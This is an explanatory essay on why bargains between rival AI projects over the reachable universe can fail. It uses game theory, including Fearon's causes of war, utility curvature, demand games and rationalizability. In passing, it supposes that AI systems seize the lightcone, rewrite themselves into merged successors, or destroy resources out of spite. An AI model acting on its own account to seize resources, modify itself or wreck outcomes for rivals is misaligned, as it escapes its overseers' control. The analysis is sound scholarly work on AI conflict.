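# Why bargains over the long-term future can fail: equilibrium selection between AI projects with opposed values

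## The parties, the stakes and the puzzle

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which outcome players will reach when a game has several stable ones. In ordinary haggling, for example, a seller might accept anything above $80 and a buyer might pay up to $120, but those limits don't determine the price. The same question could arise on a far larger scale if rival developers of advanced AI, or the AI systems they build, one day negotiate over the resources of the reachable universe. Many compromises could suit all of them better than a fight, but they could still fail to agree on one because each side prefers a different compromise and may hold out for it.

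The standard case has two AI projects, A and B. An AI project is a company, state or coalition that builds advanced AI and bargains directly or through its AI systems. A and B have opposed values, meaning each finds the other's use of resources worthless or worse. Each is strong enough to seize a large share of the resources, or at least to spoil it for the other. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a simplified version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a human-built AI that turns matter into paperclips meets an alien one that turns matter into thumbtacks. Alexander adds that nobody knows what a losing superintelligence could do to thwart its conqueror. It might, for instance, set off a collapse of the vacuum that destroys the universe.

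### What there is to divide

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits what anyone here can ever affect. *Cosmology* (2014) describes the future half of an observer's light cone as everything the observer can possibly influence. In a bargain over "the lightcone", the prize is the part of the universe that people or machines starting from here can still reach or influence, with all its resources.

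The reachable region is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Its size can be roughly estimated from the cosmological model in *Dark Energy and the Observable Universe*, which rescales time so that light always covers one unit of distance per unit of time. On this scale, the present is at 3.3 and the end of time is at 4.5. Light from the beginning has therefore covered 3.3 units, while a signal that leaves today will cover only 1.2. The reachable radius is thus a little over a third of the radius of the observable universe, and the reachable volume is about a twentieth of the observable volume. The region is also shrinking. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 are now crossing our event horizon. Light that leaves them from now on will never reach us and, by the same geometry, nothing that leaves here now will reach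 them.

The pressure to settle the division early comes more from competition than from astronomy. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the run-up to an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI. One of the two powers might come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take all future resources. While nobody knows which power that will be, both have a reason to agree on shares. Once one has the lead, it has little reason to share anything, so a deal has to be made before then. The deal might also last if AI systems enforced its terms even against the party that built them, though Forethought does not claim to know that this would work. A party that grew confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong motive to defect, and Forethought mentions more modest deals that expire or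 cover only some resources. The assumption that the division would be permanent is debatable.

The most familiar form of bargain is a treaty between states. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources and install automated monitoring and enforcement. AI systems could also do the bargaining. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, such as diplomacy between national AI projects or negotiations over norms for settling space. A reader's comment on the fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a treaty that caps one AI at 25% of space's resources and another at 50%, and has a third AI police the caps.

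Instead of dividing territory, two AI systems could agree to pursue a mixture of their goals, an arrangement called a values handshake. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they rewrite themselves as a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander sees two advantages over dividing territory. The successor can use each resource for whatever it suits best, and it presents a united front to any third party. Human developers could similarly bargain over the model spec (the document that sets out how an AI system should behave) of a successor they train together. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes roughly this for the United States and China, but concedes that the idea is far outside current political debate.

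### A small example

Suppose the lightcone consists of 100 units. If A and B fight, they destroy 40 units and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 60, so each can expect 30 on average. This adapts an example from Fearon's political science paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which two parties can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight a war that either may win.

Breakdown is the outcome in which the two sides make no deal. The disagreement point is what each side expects to get from breakdown, here 30 units each. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. In whole units, it runs from 31 for A and 69 for B to 69 for A and 31 for B. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Every division that hands out all 100 units is Pareto-efficient, but breakdown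 is not, since an even split would give each side 20 more units.

Now suppose that each project names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for; if they total more, they are incompatible and the bargain breaks down. Suppose both ask for 50. A would get less by asking for less, and would get only 30 by asking for more, because the demands would then exceed 100. The same is true of B. This pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side gains by changing only its own. A demand of 60 by A and 40 by B is also a Nash equilibrium.

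Opposed values do not rule out a deal here. A has no use for anything B makes, and every unit that goes to B is one that A does without, so their interests in the division are directly opposed. But both lose when 40 units are destroyed, and a deal can save those units. A conflict is strictly zero-sum only if any gain to one side is an equal loss to the other across all outcomes, including breakdown. No compromise could help both sides in such a conflict.

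How close opposed values come to this depends on how much each side minds what the other does. Suppose each project finds a unit in the rival's hands half as bad as a unit in its own hands is good. An even split is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 to each, and a fight is worth 30 − 15 = 15. Both sides still prefer the deal, although neither would now accept less than about 43 units. If a unit in the rival's hands is as bad as one's own is good, the even split and the fight are both worth zero, and the conflict is zero-sum. Past that point, no division beats a fight for both sides. A deal about what each does with its share might still help, if each gave up the uses that the other minds most.

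### Why fight at all?

Wars destroy lives and resources, and both sides know this before they start, so some settlement would give each of them more than it could expect from fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. His puzzle applies to any parties that can hurt each other.

Let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what each side loses by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both sides do better with any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> and exists however lopsided the odds are. How wide it would be for real AI projects, and so how much a deal would be worth, is a separate question. Fearon concluded that many popular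 explanations of war fail to explain why states pass up a bargain that both would prefer to war. These include the lack of a world government to restrain states and each side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses by fighting.

The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, and that rational parties would recognise this even if their estimates of it differed. The second is that the prize is divisible, and a region with so many galaxies seems almost perfectly divisible. The third is that the parties don't prefer a gamble on everything to a sure share of the same average size. Fearon thought this plausible for state leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power, but it need not hold for an AI system.

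In their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied the puzzle to AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. They attribute costly conflict between rational agents to three causes: private information, inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination. "Rational" here means only that an agent maximises its expected utility, and conflict is "costly" if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of the series that sets out these causes, Clifton builds on Fearon and argues informally that they cover all but a few implausible edge cases.

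Private information is what one side knows, and the other does not, about its own strength or willingness to fight. If A and B are each certain of victory, each expects 60 units from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. They could correct the error by pooling what they know, but each also has a reason to lie, because a side that looks stronger gets a better deal. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. AI systems might have better ways to share such information. Clifton suggests that they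 could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have the copies report back only what the bargain requires.

Even when both sides know everything, a deal can fail because one side cannot make a credible commitment, which means binding its later conduct in a way the other side has reason to believe. Suppose that the 100 units arrive over time, ten of them now, and that A's chance of winning a fight will soon rise from 50% to 90%. B can expect 30 units from fighting at once. If B waits, the most A can offer today is the first ten units. After that, B could expect only about five units from fighting over the other 90, so A would have no reason to leave it more. Waiting therefore gives B at most about 15 units, which is less than 30, so B attacks. An even split throughout would have given each side 50, but A could not convince B that it would keep to that split once it was stronger.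 In Fearon's explanation of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. A values handshake is one possible solution, because a successor built to carry out the treaty has no separate interest in breaking it.

These remedies may come too late. Clifton points out that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors, and that a project that stops to build something more transparent may fall behind. Some limits may also remain however capable the systems become, if the only way to learn how willing a complex system is to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

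Conflict is not a puzzle when one party, given its preferences, loses nothing by it. Clifton describes two such preferences: pure spite, in which an agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another's utility, and unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. He thinks both extremes are quite unlikely. Milder versions are easier to imagine. Training that rewards an AI system for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could favour a willingness to accept losses in order to hurt them. Even mild spite shrinks the bargaining range, which makes all three causes of damaging conflict more dangerous.

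Miscoordination can still make bargaining fail when both of the other causes are absent. Suppose A and B know each other's strength exactly, and each can bind itself to anything it likes. A expects B to settle for 40, so it commits to demanding 60. B expects the same of A and also commits to 60. Both demands were sensible given what each side believed, but they add up to 120, and each side ends up with 30. Both sides judged the other's strength and resolve correctly but were wrong about what the other would demand. The ability to make binding promises does not correct that error, and can make matters worse by making a bad demand irrevocable. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* isolates this cause by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information in Fearon's sense. Bargaining in the model can still end with one side locked into demanding 50% and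 the other 70%.

Fearon gave coordination failure little weight. He mentioned a case in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and thought it farfetched that two states would fail to resolve this by talking. He is probably right about that case, since both states want the same outcome and need only reassure each other. A and B also both want a deal, but each prefers the deal that gives it 60, and telling each other so brings them no closer to choosing one.

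## How much a deal is worth, and how many deals both sides would accept

The value of a deal comes from avoiding a fight. A fight destroys resources, and it is also a gamble, which a party may dislike even if nothing is destroyed. Either drawback is enough to create a bargaining range between A and B. The width of this range depends largely on how much an extra unit of resources matters to a party that already has many.

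### Values that are linear in resources

A party has linear values if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. The usual example is a paperclip maker that values each additional paperclip as much as the last. Such a party is also risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between getting 50 units for certain and a 50% chance of getting 100.

In Fearon's formula, each side loses a fixed amount by fighting. Suppose instead that a fight destroys a fraction *c* of the lightcone and the winner takes the rest. With *p* again as A's chance of winning, A can expect a share of *p*(1 − *c*) from fighting, so it accepts any larger share. B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), so it accepts any deal that leaves A with less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The range between these limits has width *c*, and as before, better odds for A shift the range without changing its width. If the odds are even and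 a fight destroys a fifth of the lightcone, each side can expect 40% from fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives A between 40% and 60%.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) use this set-up in *Economics of Conflict*, their survey of models in which parties arm themselves and then either fight or settle. They point out that such a settlement needs no outside authority, because each side can enforce it with the weapons it already holds.

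The width of the range of deals both sides would accept depends heavily on whether the damage from fighting grows with the prize. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) also considers a fixed cost *C* that falls on the loser of a war over a prize of size *T*. A then accepts any share above *p* − (1 − *p*)*C*/*T*, so the width of the range depends on the ratio of the cost to the prize. When the prize is the lightcone, that ratio could be tiny. A war that ruined the Earth and left every other galaxy untouched would be a catastrophe by ordinary standards, but a party that values all galaxies alike would hardly count it as a cost. For two such parties, the range is wide only if fighting would damage the lightcone itself, for instance because the loser can destroy what it cannot keep.

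A deal also doesn't recover what the parties spent preparing to fight. In another of Skaperdas's models, each side first buys arms, and its chance of winning equals its share of total arms spending. Suppose a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake, and both sides expect a deal that gives each what it would get on average by fighting, plus half of the 20 units saved. Each then spends 20 units of its other resources on arms, as much as it would if it expected a war. Together they spend 40 units on arms before making a deal that saves 20. If they instead expected to split the prize evenly regardless of their strength, neither would buy arms.

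### Values with diminishing returns

Forethought's model of a deal between the United States and China does not include destruction. The power that gains a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000 units of resources, and the other falls back to 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each tenfold increase adds 1 to its utility. One unit gives a utility of 0, 100 units give 2, and 10,000 units give 4.

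At even odds, the race gives each power an equal chance of a utility of 4 or 0. The average is 2, which is the utility of 100 units. Economists call those 100 units the gamble's certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as the gamble. Each power would therefore trade its even chance of 10,000 units for any guaranteed amount over 100, so both prefer any division between 1% and 99% to the race.

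The same steps work for any odds. If A wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is 4*p* and its certainty equivalent is 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, which is a share of 10,000<sup>*p* − 1</sup>. B's certainty equivalent is a share of 10,000<sup>−*p*</sup>. Both sides therefore accept any deal that gives A a share between 10,000<sup>*p* − 1</sup> and 1 − 10,000<sup>−*p*</sup>. This range narrows as the odds become more uneven, from 98% of the total at even odds to about 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning and about 9% when it has a 99% chance. Forethought also finds that both sides accept an even split as long as *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Half the prize has a utility of about 3.7, so A rejects it only when 4*p* is higher.

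The range of acceptable deals in this model is wide mainly because the model assumes logarithmic utility and a huge gap between winning and losing. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the winner's holding times the loser's. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, it would rise from 100 units to 1,000, and the range would shrink to 10–90%. A milder form of diminishing returns would shrink the range more. Forethought uses a square-root utility in a smaller example, and the same function applied to the 10,000-unit prize gives a range of about 26% to 74%. Destruction hardly matters with logarithmic utility. If the race also destroyed a fifth of the prize, each side's minimum would fall only from 100 units to 89.

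Returns can also increase. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent for which the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. Half of all matter is worth a quarter of the maximum to this agent, while an even chance of getting everything is worth half the maximum, so it prefers the gamble. If fighting destroyed nothing, two evenly matched agents of this kind would each demand about 71% of the lightcone. No division satisfies both unless a fight would destroy at least about 29% of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. They could still avoid war by drawing lots for the whole lightcone, which would destroy nothing, provided the loser kept its word. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

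The table compares these cases at even odds. The loser keeps one unit in 10,000 in the square-root and logarithmic cases, and nothing in the others.

| How value grows with resources | What a fight destroys | Least share each side accepts | Shares for A that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Nothing | 50% | 50% only |
| Linearly | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| As the square root | Nothing | 26% | 26–74% |
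| As the logarithm | Nothing | 1% | 1–99% |
| As the square | Nothing | 71% | None |

All of these figures assume agreed odds and a finely divisible prize.

### Whether a wide range helps or hurts

In these models, the more a deal saves, the wider the range of divisions both sides would accept. When values are linear, the width of the range is the fraction that a fight would destroy. In Forethought's model, it is the surplus from the deal, meaning what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent. A large surplus therefore leaves a lot to disagree about. At even odds, if values are linear and a fight would destroy a fifth of the lightcone, A's best acceptable deal gives it one and a half times as much as its worst. In Forethought's model, the best gives it 99 times as much. A power that knows its rival would rather take 2% than race has an obvious reason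 to offer no more than that.

Skaperdas draws nearly the opposite lesson. He expects a wider range to make fighting less likely, because it can leave room for a deal despite other causes of war, such as false optimism. He thinks the severity of nuclear war has helped to prevent one so far. Suppose each side is 90% sure that it would win. If values are linear and a fight destroys a fifth of the lightcone, each side demands at least 72%, and no deal is possible. With Forethought's numbers, each demands only about 40%, so even two sides this overconfident could agree on any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

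A wide range of acceptable deals also protects a division against later changes in strength. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that sets the rebels' share of a country's resources before a random shock reveals how strong the rebels are. Either group can then go to war for all the resources. The more destructive war is, the larger the set of shocks after which both groups prefer their shares to war. The same is true in the linear case above. If a fight destroys a fifth of the lightcone, an even split holds as long as A's chance of winning stays between 37.5% and 62.5%. If it destroys more than half, an even split holds at any odds, because even certain victory would bring less than half the lightcone.

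These results concern whether the parties would accept a given division. They don't explain how the parties choose one from many, and a wide range can do harm at that stage. How much harm it does depends on how badly each side wants a better deal than the one on offer. Suppose A could have an even split but considers holding out for the best deal B would still accept, at the risk of a fight. If values are linear and each side has even odds of winning the fight, A stands to gain as much as it could lose, however destructive the fight. Holding out is then worthwhile if A thinks B is more likely than not to give in. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, going from half the prize to 99% of it raises A's utility by only 0.3, while ending up in the race lowers it by 1.7, so A would have to be at least 85% sure that B would give in. Diminishing returns therefore make the range much wider but give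 each side less reason to push for the far end of it. Linear values combined with a very destructive fight look more dangerous, since each side has a lot to lose but would still hold out if the other were only slightly more likely than not to give in.

### Trades between parties that want different things

So far A and B have wanted the same units for different purposes. If they also differ in which resources or outcomes they care about most, a deal can produce a gain as well as avoid a loss.

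Tomasik illustrates this with two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and with it the lightcone. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

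The ecologists, however, value some parts of an ecosystem more than others. They may care more about the number of species than the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. Some might accept lifelike robots, or simulations that leave out the suffering. The welfarists could therefore propose removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of everything. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as total victory, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

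Tomasik explains this by saying that both groups have diminishing returns to control, since each can satisfy its most important concerns first. He draws the possible compromises as a curve that bulges outward, and for illustration uses E = 100 − W²/100, where E is the ecologists' value and W is the welfarists'. On that curve, the deals that both sides prefer to the race run from 50 for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists to about 71 and 50. If the curve were a straight line, the only deal left would be 50 each, which gives neither side more than the race does. So here too, a larger gain from compromise comes with a wider range of acceptable deals.

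Linear values do not rule out such trades. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side wants planets, whose iron and carbon it can turn into steel paperclips, while the other wants stars to power simulations of happy lives. Suppose the lightcone contains 50 units of stars and 50 of planets. A values a unit of stars at 1.5 and a unit of planets at 0.5, and B has the reverse preferences. Each side values the whole lightcone at 100, so an even chance of winning it all is worth 50, as is an equal split of both resources. If A takes all the stars and B takes all the planets, each gets 75. Both sides gain from this trade even though fighting would destroy nothing and neither side minds risk. A could also demand some of the planets and get up to about 83 before B would prefer to fight.

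War tends to leave the winner with plenty of one thing and not enough of another. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a country that conquers land whose people flee. The winner then has too few workers for its land, and the loser has too little land for its workers. Skaperdas adds that a peaceful split in proportion to military strength may not be efficient either, since the parties may still gain by trading land for other goods afterwards.

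A single use of resources can sometimes serve both sides. Tomasik imagines a staple with room inside for a paperclip. A staple maker would not normally include the paperclip, but it could offer to in return for a larger share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, calls this a hybrid good. Their example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would largely satisfy both people who think that only bliss matters and people who care mainly about wisdom.

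### What happens if both sides' values are linear

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the gains from trade between moral views could be enormous. If most people want something like a pleasant version of ordinary life, they could have the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, took all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People could also trade because they differ in patience, in attitudes to risk or in which places they care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats could undo much of the gain.

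Moorhouse and MacAskill are far less hopeful about groups whose values are linear and who don't discount the future. Such a group wants as much as possible of whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, which may be something very specific. If two groups have different targets of this kind, a compromise product will probably be a poor version of both. Two linear groups that divide the lightcone evenly each get half of what total victory would bring. Using the whole lightcone for a hybrid good is better for both only if each group values a unit of the hybrid more than half as much as a unit of what it would have made alone. Tomasik's wildlife compromise passes this test at 60%, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many compromises between linear views would.

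Parties with similar values may even gain less from a deal than parties whose values differ more. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Nothing they could build would count as worship of both gods, so each has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

This argument weakens the case for hybrid goods more than the case for exchanging planets for stars, which requires only that the two sides' projects differ in what they use. But that difference may be small. If A valued stars at 1.1 and planets at 0.9 and B did the reverse, a full exchange would bring each of them 55 instead of 50. Two projects with advanced technology might both want mostly energy and raw matter, and would then have little to exchange. Moorhouse and MacAskill are judging what is likely, and nobody has shown how specific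 the targets of real AI systems or future people would be.

The dispute matters more if linear values become common, and the two authors give a reason to expect this. People spend first on wants that a little money can satisfy. Once they are millions of times richer, most of their resources will go to the wants that are hardest to satisfy, and linear wants are never fully satisfied. These wants can be selfish. Someone might want ever more copies of themselves in bliss, or galaxies to own as collector's items. If someone wants more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has, every gain for the rival is a loss for them, and the conflict is close to zero-sum. Extended reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers could also lead more people to linear views.

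This is in tension with the logarithmic utility in Forethought's model of the two great powers. That model assumes that the parties care mainly about the order of magnitude of what they control, but if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about the effect of great wealth, that may stop being true at the scale the bargain is about. Most real parties would probably have both kinds of want. Suppose a fifth of what a party cares about needs only the first 1% of the lightcone, and the other four-fifths is satisfied in proportion to what it gets beyond that. If the alternative to a deal is an even chance of getting everything or nothing, the party accepts any share above about 38%. If half of what it cares about needs only that first 1%, then with the same alternative it accepts any share above 1%. The width of the range can therefore depend on how much weight a government, or an AI system acting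 for it, gives to survival and comfort compared with filling the universe.

In the extreme case, two parties have purely linear values, need the same resources and have no use for a hybrid, so a deal can only save them the damage from fighting. If one side could win cleanly, that damage might be slight, and they would lose little by failing to agree. If the loser could ruin most of the lightcone before being defeated, both would prefer nearly any division to fighting, but they would still have to agree on one.

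## Why many divisions, and some breakdowns, are equilibria

When A and B each name a demand without seeing the other's, and fight if the demands can't both be met, they are playing a version of the demand game, which John Nash introduced to study bargaining. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) is about parties whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and who can count on any agreement they make being enforced.

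Few real negotiations are this abrupt. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, think the game captures what matters when both sides can commit to a demand. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often make such commitments, but AI systems might find it easier.

### Every division in the range, and some that nobody wants

If breakdown is worth 30 to each side, every division that hands out all 100 units and gives each side more than 30 is a Nash equilibrium of this game, including an even split and a 60–40 split. In whole units there are 39 such divisions, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to favour one over another.

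Breakdown can be an equilibrium too. Suppose both sides demand all 100 units. A could make the demands compatible only by asking for nothing, which is worse than the 30 it gets from a fight, so A has no reason to change its demand, and neither does B. The same is true whenever both demand more than 70, because each then leaves the other less than it would get from a fight.

These breakdown equilibria are fragile, however, because they require each side to be certain that the other will not settle. B can get 30 by fighting, so it has no reason to demand less, and a demand above 70 by A will almost certainly lead to a fight. A would do at least as well with a more modest demand, and better if there is any chance that B's demand is modest too. Two projects with the slightest doubt about the other's refusal to settle would probably avoid this kind of breakdown, but the rules of the game allow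 it.

The problem can also arise when parties take turns making offers. If there are two parties and they dislike delay, there is often only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible, and economists have used this result to argue for one particular division. But Binmore and colleagues describe exceptions. When both sides lose the same fixed amount for each round of delay, there are many equilibria, and if that amount is small, in some of them the parties refuse offers before they agree. When three parties take turns, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, provided that a round of delay reduces the value of their shares by no more than half. Binmore and colleagues therefore question the common view that rational, fully informed parties must reach an efficient outcome when they lose almost nothing by haggling.

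### Two demands, three equilibria

The probabilities are easy to work out in a smaller game where each side can demand only 60 or 40 of the 100 units. Anything unclaimed is lost, and both sides get nothing if bargaining breaks down. The same game arises when both sides have already demanded 60 and each gets one chance to back down and accept the remaining 40. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
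|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one side demands 60 and the other demands 40, which add up to exactly the amount available. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses between the two demands at random with fixed probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that B demands 60. If A demands 40, it gets 40 for certain. If A demands 60, it gets 60 with probability 1 − *q* and nothing otherwise, an average of 60(1 − *q*). A is willing to choose at random only if the two demands are worth the same to it, so 60(1 − *q*) = 40 and *q* = 1/3. By the same calculation for B, A also demands 60 with probability 1/3.

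Each side therefore demands 60 a third of the time, so the chance that both do and bargaining breaks down is 1/9. Each expects 40 units, the amount it could guarantee by demanding 40. Together they expect 80 of the 100 units. Of the missing 20, about 11 are lost to breakdown and about 9 go unclaimed because both sides sometimes demand only 40.

The randomness can come from a device such as dice, or it can represent each side's uncertainty about a rival whose choice depends on details that side cannot see.

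### When fighting costs less

Now suppose each side gets 30 from breakdown, as in the original example. Demanding 60 is then worth 60(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, which equals 40 when *q* = 2/3. Each side demands 60 two-thirds of the time, and the chance of breakdown rises from 1/9 to 4/9. Each side still expects only 40, even though breakdown is less damaging.

If A holds out for 60, it gains 20 units if B gives way. If B also holds out, A loses the 40 it could have had, less whatever breakdown pays. When breakdown pays more, this loss is smaller, so holding out would be the better choice unless B also held out more often. If breakdown pays *d* to each side, where *d* is less than 40, each demands 60 with probability 20/(60 − *d*). At *d* = 35, that probability is 4/5, and breakdown happens 64% of the time. If fighting also destroyed things the parties already had, so that each counted breakdown as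 a loss of 140, the probability of demanding 60 would be 1/10, and breakdown would happen 1% of the time.

The formula for the mixed equilibrium is useful even if we doubt that each side would set its probabilities to keep the other indifferent. A's best choice is to demand 60 if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is below 20/(60 − *d*). That threshold is one-third when breakdown is worth nothing to A and two-thirds when it is worth 30, so a milder fight makes holding out reasonable for a wider set of beliefs.

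This assumes that the demands stay at 60 and 40. More destructive weapons discourage a fixed demand, but they also widen the bargaining range, which may encourage larger demands. If each side holds out for the most its rival would accept, a more destructive fight therefore raises the gain from holding out as well as the loss. This is why, in the earlier comparison with an even split, a party with linear values needed the same confidence to hold out however destructive the fight was.

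### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The game closely resembles Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses Chicken as its standard example of a bargaining problem. The 60/40 game differs in that a side that gives way gets 40 whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves in Chicken does better if the other swerves too.

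The two match if A and B share the 20 unclaimed units when both demand 40, so that each gets 50. In the mixed equilibrium, making breakdown less destructive then leaves both sides worse off. If breakdown gives each side nothing, each demands 60 with probability 1/5, breakdown happens 4% of the time, and each side expects 48 units. If breakdown gives each side 30, each demands 60 with probability 1/2, breakdown happens 25% of the time, and each side expects 45.

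The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different kind of problem. The economists Farrell and Rabin give a version in which two partners choose how hard to work. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Slacking is better for each partner whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's choice, and the only equilibrium is for both to slack. Both know they would be better off if they both worked hard, but neither has a reason to do so.

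In the 60/40 game, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If B is going to demand 40, A does best to demand 60, and if A is going to demand 60, B does best to demand 40, so a deal needs no enforcement once both expect it. Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that nobody can free-ride on such an agreement, because a side that departs from it hurts itself as well as its partner.

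This difference affects which remedy would work. The partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma could solve their problem if each could commit to working hard on condition that the other did too. But A and B could use the same power to commit to incompatible demands. A real bargain over the lightcone might involve both problems, since the parties would have to choose a division and then keep to it for a very long time.

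### Three ways to end in breakdown

A bargain can break down even when both sides predict each other perfectly. If A and B each demand everything, and each knows the other will, they are in a bad equilibrium because neither gains by asking for less alone. Better information about each other would not help them. To reach a deal, they would have to lower their demands together.

Breakdown in the mixed equilibrium is bad luck. Each side correctly estimates a one-in-three chance that the other will demand 60, takes a risk worth taking at those odds, and loses. The two sides can avoid this by coordinating their random choices. If a coin toss decides which side gets 60, the demands are always compatible and each side expects 50 units instead of 40. Farrell and Rabin describe a method that needs no coin, in which both sides say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the answers match, one side gets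 its preferred outcome, and if they differ, the other does. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle on such a fair method, and think it more plausible that each side would argue for its own preferred outcome.

Bargains can also fail because each side misjudges what the other will demand. Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other will demand 60. Demanding 60 then yields 60 × 3/4 = 45 on average, while demanding 40 yields 40, so both demand 60 and breakdown is certain. Each side made the best choice given its beliefs, but the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because either side would have done better to demand 40 given what the other actually did. If both had thought the chance was one in two, both would have demanded 40 and wasted 20 units.

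DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term miscoordination for cases where each side plays its part in some efficient equilibrium, but the two parts belong to different equilibria. In their example, two people leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each person gets a payoff of 3 from meeting at their own favourite time, 1 from meeting at the other's, and nothing if the assistants fail to agree. If each assistant is confident enough that the other will yield, both insist on their own user's favourite time and the meeting never happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this outcome a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each side's strategy is best given its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The assistants can read each other's code, but this alone does not prevent the failure.

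Bad luck and mismatched beliefs can look identical from outside, since both end with two demands for 60. A coin toss would prevent either kind of breakdown, but whether a side would accept one depends on how likely it thinks the other is to demand 60. A side that puts the chance at one in four expects 45 units from holding out, so it would prefer the toss, which is worth 50 on average, while a side that puts the chance at one in ten expects 54 and would refuse. The two options are worth the same when the chance is one in six. The more confident each side is that the other will back down, the less reason it has to agree to the toss.

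### What rationality rules out

In 1984, two economists independently showed that rationality does not rule out mismatched beliefs between two parties. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) starts with an ordinary standard for rational choice under uncertainty, in which a person forms probabilities consistent with everything they know and then does what is best given those probabilities. He assumes that every player meets this standard, that every player knows this, that every player knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it under all these assumptions.

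Both demands in the 60/40 game are rationalizable. A can justify demanding 60 by expecting B to demand 40. A can explain B's demand by supposing that B expects A to demand 60, which B would expect if it thought that A expected B to demand 40. This reasoning can circle forever without contradiction. B can reason the same way with the roles reversed, and both then demand 60. The lecture notes of MIT OpenCourseWare give a quicker test, which is to cross out every strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeat with what remains. Strategies that are never crossed out are rationalizable. Each demand is the better reply to the other, so neither is crossed out.

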